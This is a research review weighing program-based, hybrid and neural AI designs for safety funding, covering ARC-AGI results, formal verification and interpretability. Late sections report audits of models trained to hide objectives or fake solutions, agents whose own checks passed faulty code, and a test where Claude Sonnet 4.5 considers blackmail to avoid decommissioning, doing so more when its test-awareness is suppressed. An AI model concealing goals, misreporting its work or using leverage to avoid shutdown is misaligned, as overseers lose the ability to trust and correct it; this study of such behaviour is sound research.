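François Chollet's best-known criticism of language models is that they are a dead end and that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said this on a podcast in 2024, and Afifi-Sabet quoted it in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. His more recent writing is milder. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) accept that current reasoning models can reliably automate a type of task if their training data cover it well and the task provides feedback that can be checked. They still think AGI needs new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

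In early 2025, LeCun told AFP that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, Fortune reported. In November 2026, Elon Musk claimed that an AI-assisted mathematical proof showed superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robots close to matching an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a response that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

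LeCun's alternative is still a neural network. Of the two best-known sceptics, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. If LeCun is right, interpretability researchers may have to rebuild tools they designed for transformers, but program-based safety work gains little. It gains much more if Chollet or Marcus is right.

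The main argument on the other side is the rate of progress. _AGI, ASI, A*I_, a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a glance at this rate suggests arrival by 2026 or 2027. The post also shows that leading developers disagree. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says it is hard to know what is needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says only about half of his company's effort is scaling.

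Astral Codex Ten estimates how soon a new approach might arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait will last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning is about sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within about five years and a 38% chance within ten. But the rule uses only elapsed time, and a successor to deep learning might not consist of readable programs.

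The essay's other argument, more relevant to which design will dominate, is that developers have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep improving. A program-based system would therefore have to be clearly better than the leading networks, or arrive after they had stopped improving, to attract the money it needed to catch up.

### The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI is a good test of Chollet's view because he designed it to reward the kind of abstraction that programs express well. Each task in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, built from basic ideas such as objects and counting. A short program can often express such a rule, but three examples are very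 few for training a conventional network.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in the same format, came out in early 2025. The best scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026. Very different kinds of systems contributed to the early part of that rise.

NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, used a neural network. Its developers generated large amounts of artificial training data and used test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights on each new task's examples before it answers. The second- and third-place teams also relied on neural networks. Program search did better in the competition's paper awards. One runner-up, Pang, evolved Python programs and used library learning.

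Commercial language models soon outscored the competition entries. The company Poetiq then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score with a refinement harness, software that runs a model repeatedly and uses feedback to improve its answer. Chollet and colleagues report that using the harness cost about 38 times as much per task.

The best evidence for search without a neural network is AlexNot, a system that Case and Danger presented in their self-published *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search for short programs that reproduce the examples.

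| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Tasks | Cost per task | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public | $0.000035 | program search, no network |
| NVARC | 24.03% | private | $0.20 | network retrained on each task |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | 31.53% | competition leaderboard | not given | both |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | ARC Prize's verified result | $0.81 | language model |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | ARC Prize's verified result | $31 | language model with repeated refinement |

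AlexNot's score is impressive for the price, but its developers could see the public tasks. The combined result beats NVARC's score by 7.5 percentage points, which suggests the two systems solve partly different tasks. But the comparison is inexact because the scores come from different sets of tasks.

In an experiment at Cognizant's laboratory, a small transformer solved ARC-AGI tasks better than a guided search did. According to the company's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the researchers first tried to train a scoring function to steer an evolutionary search towards the correct grid, but it worked less well than they had hoped. The transformer, which they had built to supply candidate answers, scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

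Chollet and colleagues describe nearly all the successful methods of 2025 as "refinement loops" that improve a program step by step. They count a network's weights, and even a model's written reasoning, as programs. This definition reasonably describes the search process, but it would make Chollet's prediction almost impossible to refute. It also removes the distinction that matters for safety, since nobody can read the rule in NVARC's weights the way they could read one of Pang's Python programs.

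ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it has written.

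The same model reached 99.9% on another harness, which uses OpenAI's own system for managing context. This system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's system even with reasoning switched off. It also corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol took the test on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

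With OpenAI's context system, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. For this kind of game at least, a large network learned from very little experience, which many advocates of program search thought networks could not do.

### Networks that write programs

ARC Prize's account of how Astra played makes the result harder to classify. In its notes, the model described each game's objects, rules and planned moves in compact symbols, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for one plan. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, but not a full programming language.

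In a separate test, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. In effect, it wrote code that served as a world model, which predicts how the game responds to actions.

Smaller models can work this way too. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won first prize for open-source entries to ARC-AGI-3 with a system in which a small language model writes and runs Python as it plays. The second- and third-placed systems used models that chose their moves directly, according to ARC Prize. Tufa Labs found that its model did worse with hand-built tools and better when it was allowed to improvise. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a hybrid safe by giving it a fixed set of verified tools, because the model may do better with code that nobody has checked in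 advance.

The Astra scores seriously weaken the claim that general problem-solving requires a separate program search, because the model nearly completed the benchmark in a test where its own weights carried out the rules it had worked out. They are much weaker evidence about whether a better architecture exists. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The designs also had very unequal resources, since AlexNot was a two-person project that ran for 30 seconds of processor time per task, while Astra came from one of the richest AI companies. Nobody knows how well program search would do with comparable investment.

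The imbalance in investment is, however, evidence about which design will dominate. It favours networks, and also hybrids, which developers can build by giving an existing network a way to run code. Programs do exact calculations with little compute and can be reused, so they are useful to a network that can write them. They can also check a network's work. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, describes a language model that generates an answer and a symbolic component that tests whether the answer makes logical sense.

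These arguments make hybrids the most likely alternative to a pure network, but mostly hybrids in which the network controls the system. Developers also face some commercial pressure against readable reasoning. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning. A developer would have to give up speed and accuracy to make the model depend on notes that people can read.

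### Probability ranges

The ranges below are judgements about the most capable systems in wide use ten to twenty years from now, and were not calculated from a survey or formula. A system counts as a hybrid here only if explicit programs play a substantial part in determining its actions, so a chatbot that occasionally runs a calculation still counts as a neural network.

| Dominant design | Range |
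|---|---|
| Neural network | 40–75% |
| Hybrid | 20–55% |
| Program-based | 2–10% |

The Metaculus forecast leaves about 5% for everything outside deep learning, and program-based AI is only part of that. The upper limit of 10% allows for Krueger's greater doubt and for the long time in which something new could appear. The ranges for networks and hybrids are wide mainly because the boundary between them is unclear, so two people could agree on every technical detail of a future system and still classify it differently.

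In the worked allocation, doubling the probability of hybrids to 40% raised the share for program-based work from 25% to 36%. That result assumed usefulness scores of 0.8 for program-based work and 0.5 for interpretability in a hybrid. If the network makes most of the hybrid's decisions, scores of 0.4 and 0.8 may be more realistic. With those scores, the share is 23%, even with the probability of hybrids at 40%.

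Some observations would justify changing the ranges:

- If a system without a neural network matched the leading models on a new benchmark with hidden tasks, the program-based range should rise sharply. A strong AlexNot result on ARC-AGI-3 would be a smaller step in that direction.
- If leading models lost much of their ability on long, practical tasks when developers stopped them from running code, hybrids would become more likely. If they lost little, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest for short games, pure networks would.
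- If companies began to deploy systems that keep a growing library of their own programs and let those programs choose most actions, hybrids would become both more likely and easier to verify.
- If language models stopped improving despite much more computing power, all three ranges should widen. Most of the probability that today's transformers lost should at first go to other neural networks, since LeCun and many other critics of language models still expect to use them.

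## What program-based safety methods have been shown to do

In the worked allocation, program-based work scored 0.8 if hybrids dominate and 1 if program-based systems do. Whether those scores are justified depends on how well program-based methods work. The best evidence is that language models can now write some fairly large programs together with proofs that the programs meet a written specification. There is far less evidence that anyone can build a capable AI out of readable programs, or write a specification that covers the harms people worry about most.

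### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broad proposal for using such proofs. It has three components:

1. A world model predicts what will happen if the AI produces a given output.
2. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the AI, or one particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It issues a certificate that other people can check.

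Suppose an AI designs drugs. The world model predicts what a proposed molecule does in the body, the specification limits how toxic it may be, and the verifier checks each proposal against that limit before a laboratory makes the molecule. If a full proof isn't possible, the verifier can instead give an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The AI that proposes the molecules can be an opaque neural network, because the verifier only has to check the network's output. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore doesn't depend on program-based AI becoming the dominant approach, which is one reason to assign this kind of work an above-average transfer value.

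The world model is the ambitious part. Without one, a verifier can prove what an AI outputs for a given input, but not what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A black-box simulator is level 1. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is one proven to agree with the laws of physics. They rank specifications similarly, from none at all, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete account of everything humans might want.

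Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this guaranteed probability is 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but only about 37% if it is one in a thousand. A proof about a long plan is therefore not much use unless the model is extremely accurate.

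Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This shows that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI's own weights, but not that anyone could write one that experts can audit. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose that the model list everything a person might do and that the verifier prove safety in every case. This approach is sound, but fewer useful plans will pass as the list gets longer.

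### A world model that people can read

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis has proposed building a powerful world model without an agent attached and making it readable from the start. People could then use it to answer scientific questions, including how to make AI safe.

He would compress a large body of data by searching for its shortest description in a language that people understand, such as Python. Repetition adds length, so the shortest description should store shared information once, in higher-level concepts. For example, it would describe a cell as a cell instead of listing molecules every time. It would define each new concept in terms of simpler ones, so a reader could trace any term back to plain Python. A neural network would be a long way to write the same thing, since every weight adds to the length.

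Ruthenis divides the work into three problems: learning a higher-level concept from examples of its parts, recognising a familiar structure in a new form, and sorting raw data into sets of comparable examples. He had hardly started on the third when he published the plan. His optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

In the comments, a researcher who has published on program induction (inferring programs from data) objected that the plan needs a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that he wasn't trying to improve the field's existing tools and would draw on other theory, including information theory and recent work on deep learning. The critic replied that the field has used neural networks for years and hierarchical concepts for decades, so these ideas alone were no reason to expect a breakthrough.

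The critic has the stronger argument. DreamCoder's library shows that compression can produce reusable concepts, but only for small tasks such as sorting lists. A compressed description of biology or economics would require something new. Ruthenis may have it, but outsiders can't easily judge because he thinks researchers shouldn't openly publish detailed designs for powerful compression algorithms, which could also make AI more dangerous.

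Another commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable world model would lag about four GPT generations behind an unreadable one. If that is roughly right, few developers would choose the readable version voluntarily.

### Programs that choose or predict

An older way to get a verifiable AI is to train a neural network and then replace it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a network's choices. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and automated tools can check it far more easily than a network. The researchers proved that one tree never lost a toy version of Pong and that another kept a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks they imitated. But these tasks involve only a few numbers, such as a ball's position and speed, and a tree that worked from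 camera images would be much harder to build or read.

Recent agents mostly use programs to predict, and leave the choice of action to a separate planner. In an approach that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, calls "code as world model", a language model writes a simulator of a game instead of predicting the next state directly. The survey explains that anyone can rerun, inspect and separately verify the simulator, whereas a direct prediction is the output of an opaque network.

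WorldCoder, an early example, writes Python functions that describe how its environment changes and when the environment gives rewards. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), it repairs these functions when they don't match its observations. The method in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) searches through many versions of such a program and keeps those that best fit recorded data.

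In 2025, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to board and card games. Their language model turns a game's written rules into a Python simulator, and a tree search uses the simulator to look ahead and pick moves. They tested the method on ten games, including four they had invented for the purpose. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Once the language model has written the simulator, most of the decision-making happens in code that people can check, which makes this one of the better arguments for program-based AI. However, the baseline is a 2025 model, and GPT-6 Astra's later scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that direct play has improved a great deal since then.

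Many early code world models dealt with text or with worlds laid out on a grid. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, extended the approach to the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their system doesn't write one large simulator. It writes many small programs, each of which gives a probability for what happens next, and combines them:

P(next state) ∝ *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × *p*₃^*w*₃ × …

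Here *p*ᵢ is the probability from program *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a weight that sets how much that program counts. One program might predict that a ball keeps moving in a straight line, and another that it bounces off a paddle. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that the system learned from only a few observations and worked on levels it hadn't seen. Each program is short, but the system as a whole is somewhat harder to read because its predictions depend on all the programs and on a set of learned numbers.

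The newest systems rely more on neural networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps track of a virtual world in code, and a video model turns that code into realistic pictures. A proof about the code could guarantee that a door is locked in the virtual world, but not that the picture shows it locked.

Games suit all of these methods because the rules of a game are already written down. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes something closer to Guaranteed Safe AI. A language model would write a world model in a formal language, a verifier would look for errors, and the language model would revise it. This is a research agenda and not yet an experiment. Delgrange says existing methods for constructing provably correct behaviour need explicit, finite models of the environment, which makes them impractical in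 open-ended settings.

### Code with machine-checked proofs

Research on programs as output has produced much stronger results. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) or Lean, with a proof that the code met the specification. An automatic solver does much of the proving in Dafny and Verus, while in Lean the language model has to choose the proof steps. The models usually had five attempts at each task and were given the error messages from failed attempts.

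The headline success rates, which count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of successful solutions that the researchers inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so some of the successes proved less than they seemed to.

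Those numbers date from September 2025, and models had been improving quickly. Bursuc and colleagues also ran an older, easier test, in which the code is already written and the model has to fill in the missing proof hints in Dafny programs. The best single model's score on that test had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to whole projects. It contains 43 multi-part Lean projects built from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had to write all the code and prove every specification. The best agent fully solved 27 projects but proved nothing in the hardest ones. Agents often succeeded by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. They failed on properties that involve several parts of a project at once, partly because they tackled each proof separately instead of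 building a library of reusable results.

Standard coding agents met only two of seven specifications for distributed databases, in which several computers have to keep their data consistent. A system designed for this kind of problem, described in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), met all seven by developing the code and the proof together and learning from failed attempts. Each specification took about 6.8 hours and cost $106 on average, and the researchers estimate that experts would need about 200 times as long.

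In all of these tests, the models were given the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) also tested whether models could write their own, using 1,006 programming-competition problems. The best model wrote working code for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a proof for 13.8%. It got all three right for 6.8%.

| Test | What the AI had to write | Best single result |
|---|---|---|
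| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | code and proof | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | code and proof | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | code and proof | 17.9% |
| *VeriContest* | specification, code and proof | 6.8% |
| *Vero* | code and proof for a whole project | 27 of 43 |

The most useful evidence for a funder comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), because it used 500 real bug reports and feature requests. It found counterexamples to about a quarter of the AI-written fixes that had passed every test. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

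In one case described by Ma and colleagues, a plotting program cut off part of a chart because it had miscalculated the box around the data. The correct specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a box a million times too large would pass. The researchers say this was the usual problem with AI-written specifications, which covered only some of the required behaviour.

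The researchers report that 56% of the AI-written specifications passed their audit. But they also report that the audit rejected 51% of those from resolved issues and 92% of those from unresolved ones, which would put the pass rate below half. Either way, at least 44% failed. Correct specifications did produce a gain, but the researchers wrote them with the known fix in front of them, which a developer facing a new problem doesn't have.

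### The largest verified systems

The most impressive complete system is probably xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students use. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, with AI agents writing most of the proof. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days.

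Their main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages. The theorem has to hold for every order in which eight processor cores might act, and through power cuts. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. It was far from automatic, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper.

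The theorem has gaps that matter for safety. It doesn't guarantee that the system will respond at all, and it doesn't rule out one program reading another's data.

The seL4 kernel, which researchers verified in 2009 without language models, is larger than xv6, with about 8,700 lines of C. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 87,245 lines of Rust for three verified programs that check the answers of other software. The largest has 45,908 lines. But Verus files mix code with specifications and proofs, so these counts aren't comparable with those for the kernels. Machine-checked guarantees can cover complete systems with thousands of lines of ordinary code, and perhaps tens of thousands.

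All of this is conventional software. No general-purpose AI has a comparable guarantee about its effects on the world, and a language model's billions of weights are very different from a kernel that people designed in separate parts.

### Is a program readable because it is a program?

Much of the case for using programs as the AI assumes that people could read them. Code has advantages over weights, since it has names and separate functions, and a person can follow one calculation from start to finish. But following a calculation is easier than understanding a program, as Lee and colleagues found with the Python they extracted from small transformers.

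Ruthenis's plan makes the problem worse because compression favors short programs, which, as one of his commenters pointed out, are sometimes harder to read than long ones. Ruthenis hopes the world has enough structure for every step to be simple, but nobody can test that until someone has a compressed model of something complicated.

Large verified projects mostly avoid the need for people to read their proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count it as a benefit that nobody has to inspect their 1.6 million lines of proof, because a small trusted program checks them. A person still has to understand the theorem and the assumptions behind it. That is much less to read, but it is also where subtle mistakes are easiest to make.

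*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* shows what can happen when people rely on an AI agent's own account of its code. One checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict, because the proof didn't cover the printing step. In another case, a program accepted a false proof while reporting complete success. The agents' own checks had passed both times. Independent review and testing found the faults, including tests that deliberately introduce an error to see whether the checks detect it.

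None of these teams measured how well people understood the programs. An inexpensive experiment would be to let programmers read a large synthesised program, ask them to predict what it does in new situations or find a planted fault, and compare their results with those of programmers who can only run it. Until someone does this with programs of a realistic size, funders should treat readability as an unproven benefit of program-based AI.

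### What a correct proof can miss

zlib is a widely used library for compressing files. Ten AI agents wrote a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved that if the program compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, it returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tells what happened when the blogger had Claude attack it.

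The proof is correct, but the theorem covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, and an attacker can send any file. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a compressor that returned its input unchanged, or for a decompressor that corrupted every file made by other compressors. The project's other proofs cover more, including the compression format, but none covers the code that opens ZIP archives.

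Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual or hostile inputs and found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash it. The file's header listed the size of the contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. One such file could take down a website that used this code to open uploaded archives, even though every theorem about lean-zip would still be true.

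The same attack exposed a worse fault in Lean itself. To store *n* bytes, Lean reserves *n* + 24. On a 64-bit computer, the largest possible *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 wraps the total past zero to 23. Lean then reserves 23 bytes and starts reading far more data into them. A better specification for lean-zip wouldn't have prevented this, because every proof about a running Lean program assumes that Lean's own supporting code works.

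Even proof checking can go wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a very short, invalid proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The invalid proof exploited a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. The mismatch didn't affect the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and Lean's list of assumptions showed that the invalid proof also relied on the compiler. The Lean team fully fixed the problem within five days. Lean (2026), in a talk about the language, adds that several groups have written independent kernels, which gives further protection because a disagreement between them can expose a bug that one alone would miss.

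Defenders of verification can cite lean-zip as support. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, although such errors have been a persistent problem in ordinary compression software for decades. Both faults were outside the proofs, so they also indicate what to prove next. Any other method also has to make assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that in a formal world model they are at least written down, where people can debate them.

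This reply is convincing for software like lean-zip, because engineers know what an archive program should never do and can extend the specification after each failure. The reply is much weaker for an AI with broad powers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody has a good general definition of "harm", and that simpler stand-ins for it tend to fail when a system optimises for them. Unlike a compression program, a capable planner might find and use a gap in its specification because the resulting plan scores well.

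The world model can have gaps as well. In an example from Delgrange, a delivery robot in a warehouse discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts no collisions there, so a proof based on the model would certify the route as safe, but the model doesn't account for the forklifts that drive through. Delgrange proposes having the verifier mark unfamiliar routes as uncertified. That works if the system can identify which parts of the world its model doesn't cover, but doing this reliably is still an unsolved problem.

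These failures affect what a funder should pay for next within program-based work. Provers are improving quickly, and companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft already use Lean and have commercial reasons to make it better. Safety funders would therefore probably do more good by paying people to write specifications, try to break them and work out which harms they leave out.

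## What mechanistic interpretability has been shown to do, and how far it depends on the architecture

The worked allocation gave interpretability the highest possible usefulness score for the scenario where neural networks dominate. Experiments support that score fairly well, at least for transformers. Researchers can detect some hidden behaviour in large language models by examining their internals, and can change behaviour by altering those internals. But simpler methods often work just as well, and nobody has yet used a large model's internals to show that a dangerous tendency is absent.

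### The main methods

At every layer, a language model represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers call this list an activation.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To find out whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a researcher feeds in labelled examples of both, records the activation **x** at the last token of each, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

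P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *b*))

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the rest. Probes are cheap, but they can only look for something the researcher has already thought of. A successful probe also shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may never use.

A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

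**x** ≈ **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **c** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. There can be a million features, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one activation. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and labels it, for example as "mentions of living rooms". Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a sensible label can have no effect on what the model does next, and that one with a harmless label can contribute to deception.

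Circuit tracing tries to show how features combine. Researchers often build a more readable stand-in for part of the model, train it to reproduce the model's activations, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting graph might show a feature for explosives activating features for particular chemicals, which then make the name of a chemical more likely. Training one common type of stand-in can take thousands of hours on AI chips for a model with 9 billion weights, which is far smaller than the leading models. The stand-in may also reach the same output by different steps, so the graph could show a circuit that the original model doesn't contain.

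Researchers test whether an explanation is right by intervening on the model. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a model reveals a password whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. A researcher adds noise to the prompt until the model stops revealing the password, then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring one layer makes the model reveal the password again, that layer probably stores the link between the trigger and the password. Researchers can also delete a feature to see whether a behaviour depends on it, or steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. They typically calculate that direction as the average activation on examples of a wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. Steering often works less well on tasks that differ from those examples.

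An explanation can survive careful testing and still be incomplete. One team explained how small networks learn group operations, a type of algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then found gaps in both. If small networks take three attempts to explain, one successful analysis of a leading model is weak evidence that the analysis is complete.

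### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Their five baseline methods used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. For the sparse autoencoder method, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

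Their design roughly measures the marginal return from adding feature-based probes to the baselines. They simulated a researcher who picks the most promising method for each task, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and feature-based probes together. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

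Kantamneni and colleagues had expected features to help most when data were poor. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, or wrong labels, and found no meaningful gain in any of these conditions. Ordinary probes also did better overall on eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

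A sparse autoencoder could still be useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this idea by using the autoencoder's features to find faults in datasets, and found that simple methods could give similar results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in March 2025. It had tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes worked better, and the team lowered the priority of further basic research on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda leads the team and co-authored the Kantamneni paper, so the two results aren't fully independent.

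### Audits for hidden behaviour

An audit is a harder test because the investigator doesn't know what to look for. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Such an audit can therefore succeed, but the teams used different techniques, and four teams are too few to tell how much of the result was due to the tools rather than the researchers' skill.

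Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026, *AuditBench*) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to stop the model from confessing it, which produced 56 versions. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct.

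With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which did not use the target model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write many varied fragments of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format.

Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The worst tool steered the target model towards honesty and cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

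Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they made a large difference in one case. Without them, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With features about AI governance to guide its questions, it succeeded in 8. With either of two tools that didn't use the model's internals, it succeeded in 15.

The agent caused some of these failures. When it investigated a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, it asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour, even though the features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, so a current agent might use the same tools better. But narrow training of this kind can leave clear traces in a model's activations, so a goal that emerged during normal training might be harder to find.

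These results make behavioural testing a serious competitor to interpretability for funding. Behavioural testing needs no access to the weights and would still work if the architecture changed.

### Unspoken concepts in Claude

The Jacobian lens, a newer method developed at Anthropic, has produced better evidence that looking inside a model is useful. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the method, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

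For each layer ℓ, they measured how a tiny change in the activation at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*ℓ. To read an activation **h**, they calculated

softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ**h**))

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to convert its final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because *J*ℓ is an average over many texts, the list reflects a general readiness to mention a concept and depends less on how one sentence happens to continue.

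Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to decommission it that day. Before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage" and "threatening". It also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this second kind from the model's activations. Without the change, the model's responses called the scenario a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. With the change, its responses called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined on ethical grounds in the great majority of runs.

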